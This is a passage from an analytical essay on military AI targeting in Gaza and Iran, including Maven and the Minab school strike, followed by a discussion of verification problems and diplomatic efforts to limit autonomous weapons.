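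The dispute is partly about words, since a database that ranks people by how closely they resemble militants nearly predicts who is one. The important disagreement is over what analysts did. An officer with hundreds of names to clear may spend 20 seconds on each, even if written rules require an independent examination. The accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish how common this was across an army, but the military has not published records that would show they were wrong.

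On the deadliest day in Israel's history, the army's leaders also loosened the limits on civilian deaths, a decision that had nothing to do with software. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on October 7, 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. AI then supplied enough targets for the officers to use this authority on a very large scale.

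### Iran: what Maven does

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, shows information from many sources on a map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models use yellow boxes to mark possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video. A user can select one of these targets, compare the distance, fuel and time for the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result.

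Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand among eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000.

A language model lets users ask questions about all this in ordinary English. During the campaign that model was still Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon was working to replace after its dispute with the company. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that the combined system could rank targets by importance, read damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

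CSIS estimates that the more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours were ten times what was possible before Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets over 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defenses and 1,450 industrial sites. Use of Maven on classified networks rose 89 percent in a month, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

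The advantage was real, but these figures measure only activity. A count of targets struck doesn't show how many were correctly identified. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality," because people still validate the labels. This is possible in principle, even for an army that strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, if it assigns enough reviewers. At 20 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 42 people. Much of the target list also existed before the war, so the reviewers had longer than a day.

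### The school at Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile. But Just Security cites video of a Tomahawk striking the naval base next door that day, as well as fragments that match a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to use them.

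The school building had once been part of that base, which belongs to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that the Iranians fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. They also took down the nearby watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and colored the walls blue and pink, according to The New York Times (2026).

None of this changed the target list. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of sites, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that either that agency or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab entry. When the agency's coding reached Central Command, it still labeled the building a military target.

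The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the change years earlier and wrote a note, but the systems involved did not communicate with each other. CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool had also detected changes that never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

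The most serious allegation is that senior commanders bypassed alerts in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, which warned that some of the intelligence was years old and needed checking again. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that three sources described this to CNN, and two of them attributed it to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If the sources are right, people overrode a software check that had worked.

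### Was it the AI?

Early reports mostly suggested that AI did not cause the strike on the Iranian school. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former officers made the same argument in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They explained that the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, while a fixed base would have come from a list that analysts had built over decades. Albergotti thinks AI might have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite images, and a search of Iranian business listings found the school.

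Later accounts are less favorable. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame over-reliance on AI along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir replies that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

These explanations can all be partly true. Maven may have processed the bad record as Palantir designed it to, while its users assumed that anything on such a polished screen was current. That would be automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it. But automation bias doesn't easily explain why commanders would dismiss the machine's own alerts. Dismissing them looks more like haste, which the software made more dangerous by letting commanders act on so many old records in one day.

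Formal procedures required human review throughout. Lawyers examine proposed targets, and approval usually comes from a three-star commander. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said during the campaign that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Nobody has shown that this was false at Minab. But three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again because the operation was so fast and large. A commander can make the final decision using a ten-year-old description of a target without checking that it is still accurate.

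The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, but it had not done so by November 26, according to Newsweek. Investigators from outside Central Command gave the Pentagon their report in April. In early July, Cohen's sources said that the command had shared the details with only a handful of officers and that nobody had ordered the standard third-stage review, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the special investigation was meant to replace that review and was taking time because the failures went back years. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that by October the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections.

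Secrecy does practical as well as political harm. Cohen's sources thought lessons from the interviews could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while they were still striking Iran.

### Faster targeting and weaker checking

People often blame "speed" both when an army attacks more targets and when it checks each one less, but these are different changes. If an army attacks 1,300 sites, one percent of its records are badly out of date, and its reviewers catch nine out of ten of those, about one wrong target gets through.

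| | Reviewers catch 90% of bad records | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 targets | about 1 wrong target | 13 |
| 13,000 targets | 13 | 130 |

A tenfold increase in targets does as much harm here as abandoning the check on them, and when both happen, their effects multiply. AI is clearly responsible for much of the increase in targets in Iran. How well targets are checked depends on how many reviewers an army has and whether commanders listen to them. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls the Minab strike a human error, probably made worse by deep cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection staff. The Pentagon could instead have expanded that staff when it bought software that multiplied the number of targets.

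War also weakens checks without AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its old address three years after it had moved. Several levels of review missed the mistake. The resemblance to Minab is strong evidence that outdated data can lead to deadly strikes whether targeting is fast or slow. It is not evidence that AI made no difference, because NATO's planners in 1999 were struggling to find enough targets, while America's in 2026 had thousands.

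A proper test would compare similar wars fought with and without AI, but no such pair exists. The air campaign against Iran differed from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in its weapons, its enemy and the people in charge. Comparisons within a single campaign would be more useful. Central Command presumably knows which of its 13,000 targets had recent reviews, which had alerts that someone bypassed, and which came from image recognition instead of the old lists. Error rates for each group would show whether mistakes came from bad data, bad software or weak checking.

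The public accuracy figures are old and favor human analysts. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. The models have very likely improved since, but recognizing objects was not the problem at Minab, since an excellent model would have confirmed that there was a building at those coordinates.

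Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues that humans and machines both make mistakes but would make fewer if they checked each other. Last-mile guidance in Ukraine is the best support for his view, because the pilot is better at choosing a target while the software is better at reaching it. The same idea could work for target lists if software looked for signs of a school and a person had to resolve every alert before a strike. But critics warned at a hearing in Washington in September that AI may produce targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim that Maven has since made 5,000 targets a day possible. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each one would require more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

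Kempkey and colleagues think wartime pressure could lead armies to deploy AI before it is safe, but they call this highly conditional, because armies also want weapons that behave predictably. The three wars support this view to different degrees. Ukrainian units had a strong reason to reject drones that missed, since they suffered the consequences of every miss themselves. In Gaza and Iran, wrong targets almost always harmed people on the other side, and the checks weakened more easily.

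## Whether states can agree to limit AI weapons

An army that rarely suffers from its own targeting mistakes has little reason to limit itself, so a treaty would have to give it one. Treaties have led most states to give up poison gas and lasers meant to blind people. AI weapons are harder to limit because much of what makes one better than another is software.

### What an inspector cannot see

Huntington thought governments could limit the number of weapons more easily than their quality, and the history of battleship limits helps explain why. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a Center for a New American Security study of past agreements, notes that the Washington Naval Treaty had no provision for verification. The signers may have assumed that they could watch each other's battleships being built. Nobody can observe guidance software this way, because an autonomous drone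 may look just like a piloted one.

AI also has too many civilian uses for a general ban. "No AI" would be an unclear rule, unlike "no gas." CNAS compares a general ban to a late nineteenth-century ban on industrialization, under which states would have had to decide whether a civilian railway that carried troops broke the rule.

Inspections could reveal the capability that a state wants to protect. An inspector has to run a targeting program or read its code to find out what it does. If a Ukrainian inspector learned that Russian drones missed trucks parked under nets, Ukraine would buy more nets. A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it obeys the treaty. CNAS adds that a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors left, which is much easier than building missiles in secret.

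Inspectors may eventually be able to confirm how a program behaves without seeing its code, or leave behind a device that reports any change to it. But an innocent update just before a crisis could set off the device and look like cheating.

CNAS also suggests limiting features that outsiders can see, such as a weapon's size or range. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1987, when they banned a class of ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on all small armed drones, including piloted ones. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, but neither Russia nor Ukraine would give up a weapon it uses every day. Limits on chips would do little to restrict drones, which can run on small civilian computers.

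### Two bans compared

CNAS judges a proposed limit by whether states want it and whether they could keep to it. They are more likely to want it if the weapon seems horrible and is not very useful. They are more likely to keep to it if the rule is clear, armies can obey it in combat, rivals can check compliance, and few states have to agree. CNAS does not score the two proposals below, but applying its criteria gives roughly these results.

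| | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Human control of nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | High where jamming cuts off pilots | Low for most nuclear states |
| Perceived horror | High | Extreme |
| Clarity | Unclear for vehicles with people inside | Clear for the launch order, unclear for warnings |
| Ability to comply | Doubtful in a long war | Good |
| Verification | Poor before use, better afterward | Almost none |
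| States needed | Dozens | Nine |

A ban on AI weapons that target people would be hard to apply to vehicles, because a drone that attacks trucks also kills their drivers. If the ban allowed attacks on trucks, an army could keep the drones and retrain the software to find soldiers. CNAS found that complete bans usually last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early limits on submarine warfare, for example, collapsed when navies found them impractical in war.

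Narrow bans can still work if armies have a good substitute. States banned lasers designed to blind people permanently but kept "dazzlers," which blind them temporarily and have a similar effect in battle. For drones that choose human targets themselves, the substitute is a drone whose pilot approves each target. Jamming can disrupt the pilot's link to the drone, so better radio links or fiber-optic cables would make it easier for states to accept a ban on the autonomous kind.

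Investigators could also catch some violations by examining wreckage, as Ukrainian specialists did with the Molniya. Suppose they can recover a readable guidance module from 5 percent of the drones an army uses. If the army uses ten banned drones, investigators have a 40 percent chance of recovering a readable module from at least one. If it uses 100, the chance is over 99 percent. But the module would show only what the drone could do, not whether a pilot had approved a particular attack. Encryption might hide even the drone's capabilities, and investigators would get the evidence only after people had died.

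CNAS argues that fear of retaliation does more than legal penalties to make states obey weapons bans in war. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against countries that could retaliate with gas. A ban on autonomous weapons would likewise probably be weakest when only one side has them.

A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons does well on every criterion except verification. CNAS thinks a rival probably couldn't observe how a state uses AI in its nuclear command. This matters less than it seems, because a state that secretly let AI launch its missiles would mainly give up its own leader's control. Its rival would be in more danger but would have little reason to copy it. The exception is a state that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they gave an order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case in the 1980s,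 but reportedly left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

The rule would also permit many uses of AI, including in warning systems. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system would still formally control the launch.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022. Russia joined neither statement, and neither includes a way to verify compliance.

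The nuclear powers were less willing to accept the idea from others. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it promise to check that their weapons are legal, test them for clearly defined uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had joined by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration isn't legally binding, and much of it resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so the United States had to change little to follow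 it. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out.

Support from the two leading powers has also declined at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Summit | States endorsing the main document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
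| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

The A Coruña document contains 20 nonbinding principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons and robust testing. Even so, some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, a UN researcher said in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Several delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. China's delegate promised to help govern military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, but China did not sign.

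Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 signers, including Ukraine, which flies AI drones in combat, and Turkey, the leading seller of armed drones. Russia, India and Israel did not sign. RSIS points out that the declaration omits three of an expert commission's five main recommendations, including a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

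The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries, any of which can block a decision. Its members last added a set of rules in 2003. In 2023 they told an expert group to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

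On October 29, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, in favor of starting negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted no, Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The vote did not endorse a binding treaty. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count of states that support one is 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), so dozens of countries apparently wanted negotiations without committing themselves to a binding result.

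The treaty's members met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, whose employer campaigns for a treaty, describes how the text weakened. Most states at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday they were discussing a "framework protocol," which nobody seemed able to define. Overnight that phrase was replaced with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements." Around 2 a.m. the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were removed by 3:30 a.m.

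The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The instrument may or may not be binding, and any member can still block it. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) also reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome and that the United States and Israel opposed binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Guardian described the same night as a collapse, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

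China did not vote against negotiations in October. In 2022 it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that, among other things, kill indiscriminately and cannot be stopped once they start. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Governments did this to ban antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began withdrawing from it because they feared Russia. If Russia stayed out of an autonomous weapons treaty, its neighbors would probably face the same pressure to withdraw.

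### Rules that need no count of weapons

Some proposals don't require counting weapons or reading code. For instance, rivals could share testing practices, such as methods for checking whether a drone still works in an unfamiliar landscape, without handing over the drone or its test results. This would reveal less than the pact in which a leader shares its older discoveries.

A state that claimed to have run tests it had skipped would be hard to catch. Outsiders might notice an unusual number of accidents or a sudden cut in testing staff, but staff cuts are much easier to see in the United States than in China. Countries that buy a weapon could ask for its test records and repeat some of the tests. The UN's disarmament research institute has collected data on how highly states prioritize assurance when they buy different kinds of military AI, which could show where buyers are likely to ask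 for these records (UNIDIR, 2026).

Cheating on a testing agreement would gain a state little, since it could have skipped the tests without one. The larger risk is that good testing methods would help a cautious rival trust its autonomous weapons and field them sooner.

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an incidents agreement to govern how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near each other. They modeled it on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to keep their ships at a safe distance and not to practice attacks on each other. CNAS similarly suggests rules for how autonomous ships should move near other vessels and how armed systems should signal before they use force. Each side can use different software because the rules apply only to what the machines do.

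Both sides would usually have a recording of any violation. In March 2023, after an American Reaper drone crashed in the Black Sea, the United States said a Russian fighter had hit the drone's propeller. Russia denied it, and two days later the United States released video from the drone. It is harder to tell whether an autonomous boat rammed a ship on orders or because of a fault. The agreement would therefore work better if it held the owner responsible either way.

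This kind of agreement is mainly useful in peacetime. A state could follow it for years and change its software on the first day of a war, but until then the agreement would have reduced the risk of an accident starting one.

States could also limit where or how they use AI weapons. Two rivals might keep all armed drones out of a strip along their border or away from each other's missile submarines. Any armed drone in the area would break the rule, whatever its software, and radar or patrols might spot it. But small drones are easy to miss, and a rule for a border strip would probably not survive an invasion.

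Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose allowing autonomous weapons only where an army also has people on the battlefield. This rule has a similar advantage, because troops are easier to observe than code, whether by satellite or by journalists. But the rivals would have to agree on how many people are enough, and an army could keep its soldiers in a bunker well behind the fighting.

### Rivalry or control

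Many people see the diplomatic record as proof that rivalry blocks real limits. At A Coruña, the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma," according to Dawn. In this dilemma, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Brekelmans said Russia and China were moving very fast. UN votes partly fit his view, since several of the strongest opponents of binding rules make or use advanced weapons.

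The record also fits a different explanation, that governments accept limits that strengthen their own control and reject those that give other countries a say. This would explain why the nuclear powers promised human control of nuclear weapons in their own words but then refused to support a UN resolution on the subject. The Political Declaration also let the United States promote rules it had largely written for itself.

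Rivalry alone does not predict which states endorse principles on military AI. Ukraine endorsed the A Coruña principles while at war, and the United States refused. The United States had endorsed the two earlier documents when it was already competing with China, so the change of administration probably mattered. A change of leadership can't explain why China stopped endorsing the documents after 2023, since its leader stayed the same.

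The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Better verification should help if governments want limits but fear cheating. It will help much less if they mainly want to keep control, in which case the most promising rules are those each government would want to follow anyway. Biden and Xi agreed to a limit that neither could verify, which is hard to explain if fear of cheating is always the main obstacle.
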